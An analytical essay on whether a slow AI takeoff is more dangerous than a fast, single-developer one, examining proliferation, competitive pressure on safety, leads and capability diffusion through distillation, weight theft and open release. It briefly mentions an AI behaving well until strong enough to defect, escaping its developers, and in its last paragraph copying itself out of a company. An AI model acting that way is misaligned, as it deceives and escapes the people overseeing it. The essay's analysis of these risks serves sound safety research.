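# Proliferation and competition as dangers of a slow AI takeoff

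## What the argument claims

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, but its length would affect who has the most capable systems while it is under way. If it took a few weeks, the company or state that started it might finish before anyone else had begun. If it took ten years, competitors would have time to build comparable systems, and some of those might become available for anyone to download.

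The argument is that a slow AI takeoff is more dangerous than a fast one led by a single developer, because it spreads dangerous capabilities to more actors (proliferation) and keeps the leading developers so close together that none can be careful without falling behind (competition). Writers on the subject tend to hold the opposite view, that a slow takeoff is safer because people could study the early systems and correct mistakes before the stakes grew too high. The argument concerns two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with the help of AI, such as an attack with a pathogen that the person could not have designed alone. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

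### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, as Kokotajlo records on a page for the research group AI Impacts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, count years or decades as slow, and months, weeks or days as fast. Their division suits an argument about proliferation better, because that argument depends on whether others can respond while the takeoff is still going on. Here, then, a slow (or gradual) takeoff lasts years or longer, and a fast one lasts days to months.

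In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) measured speed by the growth of the world economy instead. On his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Growth of 3 per cent a year doubles output in about 23 years, while doubling it in four years takes about 19 per cent a year. Suppose growth in four successive years is 10, 15, 25 and 40 per cent, and output then doubles in the fifth. Output has grown 2.2-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth in those four years is 3, 5, 10 and 30 per cent instead, output has risen by only 55 per cent when the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast, even though growth had been speeding up for years.

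A fast takeoff in this sense would have few precedents. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product reaching far back into prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse.

A takeoff can be slow in calendar time but fast by Christiano's doubling test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might advance gradually yet hardly show in world output until it is close to transforming everything. Suppose, for illustration, that output outside the AI sector stays at 100 units, while AI output starts at 0.1 and quadruples every year. After about four and a half years, AI output reaches 50. Over the following year it rises from 50 to 200, which takes total output from 150 to 300. The total had grown by only half in the four years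 before this first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate and rivals had more than four years to notice.

Calendar time is a more direct measure for proliferation than the doubling test, because copying a system or training a comparable one takes time. The doubling test is still relevant because, if output doubles in four years, AI is already earning very large sums while it is much less capable than it will later become, and those sums attract competitors.

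Neither measure specifies when AI reaches human level, so a slow takeoff could start soon. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term because people hear "slow" and conclude that powerful AI is a long way off.

### Speed, continuity and concentration

Discussions of takeoff often treat three questions as one: how long it lasts, whether it breaks with earlier trends, and whether one actor ends up far ahead. A summary of Christiano's essay does this when it contrasts a breakthrough within a small group ("fast") with a continuous acceleration across a large firm or the broader economy ("slow").

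Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes between fast, discontinuous and concentrated takeoffs. He describes takeoff as a move from one level of frontier ability to a much higher and riskier level, where the frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. The move is fast if it takes little time, discontinuous if it goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else. The actor could be an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. A takeoff can have one of these properties without the others, and Carlsmith notes that it can be fast yet continuous, with no actor far ahead of another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the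 research organisation RAND, also mention work that treats takeoff speed and centralisation of ownership as separate dimensions when classifying AI futures.

A world is usually called unipolar if one actor holds the most powerful AI, and multipolar if several hold comparable AI. In the extreme unipolar case, that actor has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether an advantage is decisive depends on everyone else's position. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology that would have given its holder control of the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

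According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, the main reason Bostrom gives in his book for thinking that a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage is that its takeoff would be very rapid. But speed and decisive advantage are less closely connected than this suggests. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which deals with rivalry between the United States and China, observes that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy. Supremacy depends on the gap in ability, and a rival whose systems stay nearly as good is unlikely to lose its power. However, a small lead might widen quickly once a developer has automated its own AI research. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that even a "soft", or gradual, takeoff can give one actor a decisive strategic advantage.

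A takeoff can be slow or fast, and it can involve many actors or one. The argument compares only two of these four combinations, a slow takeoff with many actors and a fast takeoff with one. A fast takeoff with several evenly matched developers would have the same rivalry as the slow case and much less time to deal with it. Much of the criticism of a slow takeoff would not apply if one developer stayed well ahead throughout. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a slower takeoff leads to more actors, and anyone who denies that claim can reject the argument on that ground.

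### Leads, slack and the safety tax

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of another, and the same interval is the other developer's lag. Slack is the part of a lead that the leading developer can spend on safety without a rival overtaking it. The safety tax is the extra time or money a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make a system safe.

If proper safety tests take four months, a developer six months ahead of a rival that skips them can run them and still be two months ahead. With a lead of one month, the same tests would put it three months behind. If the rival ran the same tests, the leader would stay ahead in both cases. Time spent on safety is a competitive handicap only if some developers spend it and others don't, which is why the number of developers and the differences between them matter to the argument.

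### The five premises

Put in order, the argument has five premises.

1. A slower takeoff brings more actors near the frontier: more companies, more states, and more users of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify).
2. The more people hold a dangerous capability, the more misuse there will be.
3. The more developers there are, the more careless ones there will be, and the likelier it is that somebody loses control of a system.
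4. Close rivals leave a developer less time for caution.
5. A single leader would have slack and would use it well.

The conclusion is that a slow takeoff is more dangerous than a fast takeoff led by one developer.

The first premise assumes that the lead between developers stays constant. If the second developer is six months behind, a six-week takeoff is over before it starts its own, whereas in a six-year takeoff it reaches each stage six months after the first. Leads may not stay constant in this way.

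Carlsmith supports premise 3, on careless developers, by arguing that unless actors coordinate, they will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident about the systems they have built, and some will care more about profit or power than about harm to others. Even if most are responsible, having more of them raises the chance that at least one is not. For premise 4, on close rivals, he argues that a developer who would have taken more time accepts more risk to keep its place, which leads its competitors to do the same and pushes the first developer to go further. He qualifies both premises by noting that drug companies also compete hard but have not raced to the bottom on safety, perhaps because of market forces, regulation and legal liability.

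Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but the comparison between slow and fast takeoffs fails without it. The other four premises concern only the slow takeoff. If true, they show that a slow takeoff is worse than it would be with fewer actors, but not that it is worse than a fast takeoff, whose danger depends on how one developer behaves.

A little arithmetic shows the gap. Let each of *n* developers in the slow takeoff have a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *q* be the chance that the single leader in the fast takeoff causes one. The argument needs

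*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten developers at 2 per cent each, the right-hand side is about 18 per cent. A single leader would be far safer than the ten together if its risk were also 2 per cent, but more dangerous if its risk were 25 per cent. Premises 1 to 4 raise the right-hand side by adding developers, increasing the risk from each, and adding the risk of misuse. Only premise 5 keeps *q* low. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* accordingly describes the fast case as "a gamble on that particular team's ability" to prevent disaster.

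The inequality could fail for two other reasons. First, a slow takeoff may lower *p* by giving researchers more time to study the systems they are trying to make safe. If the extra time cut each developer's risk from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, ten developers together would run about the same risk as a single leader at 2 per cent. Second, failures may not be independent. Carlsmith points out that all developers share the difficulty of making AI safe. If they would all succeed or all fail together, ten developers would pose no greater risk of loss of control than one.

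Premise 5 claims that the leader would have slack and that it would use that slack well. A leader may be six months ahead when a three-week takeoff begins, but those months give it slack only if it can stop partway and wait. If the system improves too quickly for anyone to interrupt it, the lead doesn't help once the takeoff is under way. Using the slack well requires more than careful engineering, because a developer that no rival can check might also deliberately misuse its position.

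### Early statements

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted the argument's first premise, that a slow takeoff would be more multipolar, but did not draw its conclusion. They expected this because commercial developers would probably license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether a more multipolar outcome was good overall, but they saw some advantages. In the short term, having several holders of AI would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, which would give more time for safety work. A multipolar world would also depend less on any one system, so it would be less exposed to a single point of failure or to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

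Cotton-Barratt and Ord's larger reasons for preferring a slow takeoff concerned safety research. Once researchers could see what kind of AI they were dealing with, their work might be several times as valuable, and public concern might lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much research as had been done before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should try to make a slow takeoff more likely but aim technical research at a fast one, where less work would be done in total and each addition would count for more. They gave speed so much weight that they thought people should perhaps prefer AI modelled on the brain. Such AI seemed to them much harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer internal structure, but its opacity might make it slower to improve itself.

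A reader commenting on Christiano's arguments also expected many systems but drew the opposite conclusion. In a fast takeoff, the reader argued, a safe AI needs only enough ability to prevent an unsafe one from being created, and its most powerful potential opponents are humans. In a sufficiently slow takeoff, there will be several superintelligences, some of them probably unsafe, and the safe ones must compete with these despite the disadvantage of being safe. A respondent accepted that neither scenario is strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

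In a 2021 forum discussion, one participant put the worry in economic terms. After years of expecting a fast takeoff and a unipolar world, this participant had become at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, and feared this would lead to a race to the bottom. If safe systems cost, say, 10 per cent more to build, a few young laboratories might agree to pay, but a trillion-dollar company would give up a tenth of its budget only under heavy public pressure. The same participant thought the technical problem would get easier with more than one attempt. Others replied that a slow takeoff would also bring small and medium-sized accidents early enough to frighten customers and regulators into action, and that companies would anticipate this.

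*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that a slow takeoff probably means many projects, any of which might go wrong, but still concludes that a slow takeoff is safer overall. The comment on Christiano reached a more pessimistic view by describing a fast takeoff in which the first powerful AI was already safe, so it assumed the good conduct that premise 5 has to establish.

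## Does a slower takeoff bring more developers to the frontier?

The simplest argument for premise 1 is that a longer takeoff gives more developers time to begin their own before the leader's ends. Suppose that five developers trail the leader by 2, 4, 7, 12 and 24 months, and that each begins its own takeoff that long after the leader does. If the leader's takeoff lasts one month, it ends before any of the five has begun. If it lasts 18 months, four have begun by the end and the fifth is six months from starting. If it lasts ten years, all five have begun by the end and the last to start has been in takeoff for eight years.

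A longer takeoff also lengthens the period when many developers have dangerous systems at once. In the 18-month case, four followers are in takeoff with the leader only during the last six months. In the ten-year case, all six developers are in takeoff together for 96 of the 120 months.

New developers may appear as well. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, accepts that a slow takeoff probably means more actors than a sudden jump by one laboratory. It adds that the number of laboratories may grow over time anyway, as commercial incentives strengthen, barriers to entry fall and staff leave to found their own companies. The post therefore favors starting takeoff soon, while there are few leading developers. If that is right, the number of developers depends on when takeoff starts as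 well as how long it lasts, and a slow takeoff that began soon could involve fewer developers than a faster one that began decades later.

The count of followers depends on premise 1's assumption that lags stay constant in calendar time. It also gives the same weight to a follower that has just begun its takeoff and one that is almost level with the leader.

### A lag in months and a gap in ability

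Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how ability rises during a takeoff. His capability index *F* is 0 when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The index rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) · (*xK*)^ε.

Here *K* is the developer's computing power, *x* is the share of it that goes into making models more capable, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with help from a model at level *F*. Gan sets ε to one half, so four times the computing power doubles the pace. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that research with a given amount of computing power goes ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The takeoff takes 18 months, a figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Because both assumptions make progress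 speed up, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second about three.

A follower four months behind on this path is where the leader was in month 14, at 0.41. Gan's formula gives the other followers' positions in the same way, and it can also be applied to the 36-month takeoff he tests as a slow case. The table shows each follower's position when the leader reaches 1, if the follower's lag has stayed constant.

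| Lag behind the leader | Index after an 18-month takeoff | Index after a 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 months | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 7 months | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 12 months | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 24 months | not yet begun | 0.06 |

After 18 months, four followers count as having joined the leader, but only one of them has passed the halfway point in ability. At an ability of 0.41, AI makes a developer's research about 2.6 times as fast as it was at the start of the takeoff, compared with ten times as fast for the leader.

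Doubling the length of the takeoff brings the fifth follower to the frontier but does little for the others, and stretching it further does even less. How evenly ability grows matters at least as much as how long the takeoff lasts. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, the follower that is four months behind never gets above about 0.54, however long the takeoff lasts, because the extra time goes into the slow early stretch and the last few months stay steep. Ten years of such doubling would multiply computing power a millionfold, so growth in a real ten-year takeoff would probably be more even. If ability rose at a constant rate over the ten years, the same follower would be at 0.97 when the leader finished.

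Gan uses these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not as estimates, and a different index would have a different halfway point. There is some evidence, though, that real progress has been speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When progress is faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. If reasoning models raised the pace only once, the gap would widen once and then stay the same, but it will keep growing if the pace keeps rising.

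*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower on the same index and measures how far ahead the leader is in three ways. The capability gap is the difference between their index values. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how many months the leader would stay ahead if it stopped now. For the follower at 0.41, the capability gap is 0.59 and the calendar lag is four months. The catch-up time would also be four months if the follower simply repeated the leader's path, but shorter if it could learn from the leader's discoveries and longer if it had fewer chips.

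Gan's equation can be used to calculate the lag of a follower that starts its takeoff four months after the leader, puts the same share of its computing power into research and learns nothing from the leader. The follower stays exactly four months behind if it always has 63 per cent of the leader's computing power, which is what the leader had four months earlier. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it has more at each stage than the leader had at that stage, and finishes only a month and a half later. With a quarter of the leader's computing power, it finishes almost ten months later. A constant lag is thus a special case, and whether real lags grow or shrink depends on how chips are divided among developers and which developers can use the others' ideas.

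### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Premise 1 would fail if one developer could pull far ahead of the others during a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would be able to gain such an advantage. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, which was how Christiano had described a slow takeoff.

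Kokotajlo starts from a claim about military history: several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So in the industrial era a 30-year lead would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage, although no state ever had one over all its rivals. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, the lead a developer needs should shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

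Kokotajlo argues that, contrary to the usual objection, the leading project can stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, every project can use all public innovations plus those it has kept to itself. The project with the most private innovations therefore has the most to build on, even if everyone else together discovers far more. If having more innovations also makes a project discover new ones faster, its advantage grows.

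Leaks and spies would work against this, but he expects them to speed up much less than research does, since people and institutions will have changed little. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. He also doubts that the leader would have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors and parent companies had funded AI laboratories through years of losses. Rivals might join forces, but a coalition that shared its research successfully would in effect be another single project.

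In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leader starts one year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks reduce this to six months midway through the takeoff. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, which would require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, but he had assumed only 10 to 100 times. At that speed-up, six months correspond to 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought sufficient.

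Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem and withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival discovers 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 3,000 such ideas to remain three years ahead.

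He compares the two developers to identical cars accelerating one after the other on the ramp to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if the second car entered the ramp three seconds after the first, it is still three seconds behind at full speed. This is the case in which every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, and it corresponds to the constant lags in the count of followers. If the leader instead makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks sharply. In Gan's equation, the growth of computing power has the same effect when the follower has as many chips as the leader, which is why a lag of four months falls to one and a half.

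Kokotajlo's revised view is close to the opposite of his first one. He thinks that the more widely the research behind a takeoff is spread, the harder it is for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that this wide distribution is a large part of what makes a takeoff soft. But he also thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have such a lead. It might gain control of a government by lobbying with the help of AI, so it would not have to defeat one in war.

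A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". On Gan's path, the follower with equal computing power finishes a month and a half after the leader, but it is at only 0.64 on the index when the leader reaches 1. If power depends on the difference in ability at a given moment, the leader might be able to dominate such a rival for several weeks, even though the rival is very close behind in time.

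### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Secrecy widens a lead because rivals cannot build on discoveries they don't know about. But a developer that stays secret by selling nothing forgoes income, and the review of the 2019 argument lists the risk that competitors who do sell will outgrow it. A company can earn income and still keep some secrecy by selling access to a model without publishing how it built the model.

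Revenue then pays for computing power, which helps produce a better model, which brings in more revenue. RAND calls the extreme form of this process a "decisive economic advantage". In RAND's model, rival blocs differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others deployment and reinvestment keep widening the gap until those behind can no longer catch up through policy changes or market competition. A reputation as the leader can add to the effect by attracting staff and investors.

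The force most specific to AI is that AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has rivals 3 to 9 months behind it and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that companies already report doing research faster with the help of their own systems. But each company reports different statistics and there is no agreed measure, so nobody can say how much this currently widens leads. The effect also depends on who can use the system. A developer that reserves its best research model for its own staff speeds up only its own research, but if it sells the model to everyone, it speeds up its rivals too.

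Leaks, theft, publication and the many ways of learning from a rival's finished product, which the next section examines, work against these forces. *Agreements Have a Clock* models such diffusion as closing a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month. A follower therefore gains most when it is far behind and very little when it is nearly level, so diffusion helps it stay close to the leader but does little to help it overtake. Theft may also speed up more than Kokotajlo assumes if AI systems become better at breaking into computers than at defending them.

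Diminishing returns may help followers even when nothing leaks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' new models with their predecessors and found that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. After controlling for how good the old model was, a stronger rival did not predict a better successor. This suggests that catching up has more to do with a developer's own weak starting point than with how far ahead its rivals are. Diminishing returns would explain this, since the first improvements in a neglected skill are the easiest, but the study cannot establish the cause. Noise could also explain part of the pattern, because a model that scored badly by chance will tend to have a successor that scores better.

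*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a related argument, which its authors had made earlier, that the gap in ability between the most expensive models and "meek" models, whose developers never increase their training budgets, could shrink. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so even a fixed budget buys more effective computing power each year. The effective computing power of the expensive models grows faster still, so the gap can shrink only if each further multiplication of computing power adds less ability than the one before.

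*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from the record that large advantages in resources do not last. By its figures, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted 109 billion dollars of private AI investment in 2024 against China's 9.3 billion, but this has not produced a durable gap in capability. That is surprising under Gan's equation. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, starts four months late and learns nothing from the leader, it is about 11 months behind when the leader finishes its 18-month takeoff, and it finishes its own almost 16 months after the leader. National totals are a rough guide to what any one company can use, but if rivals with far fewer chips do stay close, much of their progress probably comes from the leader's discoveries. They could lose that help if the leading companies became more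 secretive during a takeoff, as Kokotajlo expected them to.

### Software, chips and factories

Which of these forces is stronger depends partly on what drives the takeoff. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help build and run the factories that make chips in larger numbers. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which such feedback makes AI improve faster and faster. The first type runs on software alone, the second adds better chip technology, and the third, called "full-stack", also adds greater chip production.

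A software explosion could happen inside one company, on chips it already owns and without new suppliers, and outsiders might see little of it. It could also be very quick, because a developer can test and adopt new code much faster than anyone can build a factory. The authors expect it to concentrate power in one company or country by default.

Better chip technology requires cooperation from the firms that design and manufacture chips, and few AI developers could replace them. Expanding production also requires machine tools, materials, electricity, construction and labour from many industries in many countries. The authors therefore expect a full-stack explosion to spread power much more widely. It would also start more gradually, though they think it could eventually become very fast.

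The full-stack case supports premise 1 in a different way from the count of followers, where extra time is the cause of extra developers. In this case, the need for physical industry both slows the takeoff and brings more actors into it, so slow takeoffs would tend to have more actors even if no follower used the time to catch up.

A slower takeoff would not necessarily bring in more developers, however. A software-driven takeoff could be slow because good ideas were hard to find or experiments needed scarce chips, and still stay inside one secretive company. Suppliers can also gain power without the number of developers growing. A chip manufacturer that many countries depend on has great influence over AI without training a frontier model, and it could sell most of its output to a single customer. One type of takeoff can also follow another, since a developer that gained a large lead through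 software might use it to buy up or direct the industry that a full-stack explosion needs.

### When the premise holds

A takeoff can bring in a follower only if it lasts longer than that follower's lag. This condition is enough to distinguish a takeoff of weeks from one of decades, but it settles much less about intermediate lengths. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Model with medians of 9 to 18 months for the period he studies, and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Of the five followers in the example, three would have begun by the end of a nine-month takeoff, and all five by the end of one lasting 3.6 years.

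The followers also need enough chips, or enough access to the leader's discoveries, to keep their lags from growing as fast as the takeoff proceeds. Premise 1 is well supported if computing power is spread among several developers and much of the important research becomes public, or if progress depends on industries that no single developer controls. It fails if one company has most of the chips, keeps its software secret and reserves its best research systems for itself, even if its takeoff lasts for years.

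How close followers must come to the leader depends on the danger. For misuse and loss of control, a follower's system need only be dangerous in itself. A developer at 0.41 on Gan's index has AI well beyond the automation of machine-learning engineering, and could do great harm through carelessness even though the leader is far ahead. For premise 4, on close rivals, the follower must be near enough that the leader fears being overtaken. A slow takeoff could therefore produce many developers with dangerous systems and still leave the leader with little reason to hurry.

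## How frontier capability reaches other developers, states and users

How closely a follower keeps up depends on how it gets its capability. A company that trains a frontier model from scratch needs researchers, a lot of money and many chips. Someone who downloads a comparable model needs only the chips to run it, and someone who pays for access needs no chips. The table lists the main channels, roughly from the most demanding to the least.

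| Channel | Who gains most | What it still takes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Rich companies and states | Chips, money and researchers on the leader's scale |
| Movement of staff | Companies that can hire the leader's people | The same chips, but fewer failed experiments |
| Cheaper training | Smaller companies, later universities and individuals | Skill, and a training budget that shrinks every year |
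| Distillation (training a model on another's outputs) | Developers that already have a good model | That model, answers from a better one, and some training |
| Theft of weights | States and skilled criminal groups | Expert intruders, then chips to run the model |
| Open-weight release | Anyone | Chips to run the model, owned or rented |
| Paid access | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | A fee for each use |

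### Rediscovery and staff

Companies working on the same problem with similar tools often find similar solutions, so secrecy tends to delay the spread of an idea rather than stop it. The delay has probably grown. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought better training methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

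A researcher who changes employers knows which methods worked and which failed. This knowledge saves the new employer many experiments, but using it still requires chips, so most of the benefit goes to companies already near the frontier.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues model how a capability that only the richest developers can afford comes within reach of others. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. The price performance of hardware, *f*ₕ, turns the money into a number of operations, and the efficiency of algorithms, *f*ₐ, turns the operations into a level of performance *p*:

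*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

As hardware and algorithms improve, developers can match an earlier model's performance for less money. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021.

Each year, this improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, so the developers with the most computing power reach higher performance. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect.

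Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run. The table shows what it would cost to match that run later, at three possible rates of efficiency improvement.

| Improvement per year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost is 1 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 111 million dollars | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 28 million dollars | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 4 million dollars | 2.5 years |

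If each dollar spent on training buys six times as much every year, a company with 28 million dollars can match the leader's original billion-dollar run after two years. But if the leader spends another billion, it gets what would have cost 36 billion at the start. Its budget is still 36 times the follower's, so it keeps its advantage. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an unspecified "Capability X", which a large investor reaches first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual, by which time the other two are well beyond it.

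The access effect therefore takes more actors past any fixed level of danger, even if the leader's advantage never shrinks.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little, and smaller developers have caught up. Rising budgets have the opposite effect, because a leader that quickly raises its spending extends its lead over any follower whose budget stays the same. GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars in computing power in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million in 2023.

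The costs in the table cover only computing power. A newcomer with 4 million dollars would still have to find the data, pay engineers who can manage a large training run, and absorb the cost of failed runs.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

The three rates in the table are close to published estimates. The lowest resembles a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes this estimate, which means efficiency multiplies by 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.9 to 4.8. If the computing power that a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the combined gain is about 3.8 times a year, or roughly 800 times over five years. Kembery also cites a projection of about 1,000 times over five years.

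Two analyses from December 2025 gave higher rates. Ho and colleagues, this time combining many benchmarks on one scale, estimated a rate of roughly sixfold a year. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, identified the model that had reached each level of ability with the least training. The team found a rate of about 16-fold a year at the median level, and higher rates with other ways of averaging.

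The measured drop in training computation depends partly on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index of general ability and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 86 times fewer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly higher than both and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so both ratios are rough.

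The estimates also differ in what they count as efficiency. If a small model does well because its developer trained it on a larger model's answers, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen, but only for developers who can get such answers. An estimate of a 16-fold yearly improvement may therefore describe how fast followers catch up rather than how fast algorithms improve for the leader. The followers' rate is the relevant one for premise 1, but it would fall if the leader stopped letting others use its models.

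Kembery describes a "slipstream effect" that could make the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities fall faster during a takeoff. If the largest models can do AI research, they may find methods that need much less computing power. Small developers would benefit only if those methods spread beyond the company that found them.

### Paid access and distillation

A developer that sells access keeps the model on its own machines and sends customers only its answers. A customer with no chips or researchers can use the model the day it goes on sale. The developer can still charge, monitor use, refuse requests, close accounts or decline to sell. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders because the model could build complete software attacks without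 human help.

Paid access also makes distillation possible. A follower sends the leader's model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The answers give it worked examples of programming or reasoning that would otherwise take expensive experts or long trial and error to produce. Kembery mentions an early case, Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from textbook material generated by GPT-3.5 and matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. The follower still needs a capable model to start from, and it learns only what the answers contain.

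It is unclear how much of the leading open-weight developers' progress comes from distillation. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and several Chinese developers deny the practice.

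The leading companies are trying to make distillation harder, for example by hiding the reasoning their models write before answering. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these defences. If distillation accounts for much of the followers' progress, the defences should lengthen their lag behind the leaders.

### Theft and open release

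A model's weights are a file that someone can copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. A thief who copied such a file from a closed developer would avoid the cost of training but would still need chips to run the model.

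Thieves would also need researchers to improve a stolen model, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could change once AI systems can do the research themselves. The paper describes a threshold at which AI agents could improve quickly, for example within a year, enough to be able to cause tens of millions of deaths. The agents would need help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Beyond that threshold, a stolen model could keep improving after the theft. An AI system might also copy itself out of the company, without a thief, and then improve.

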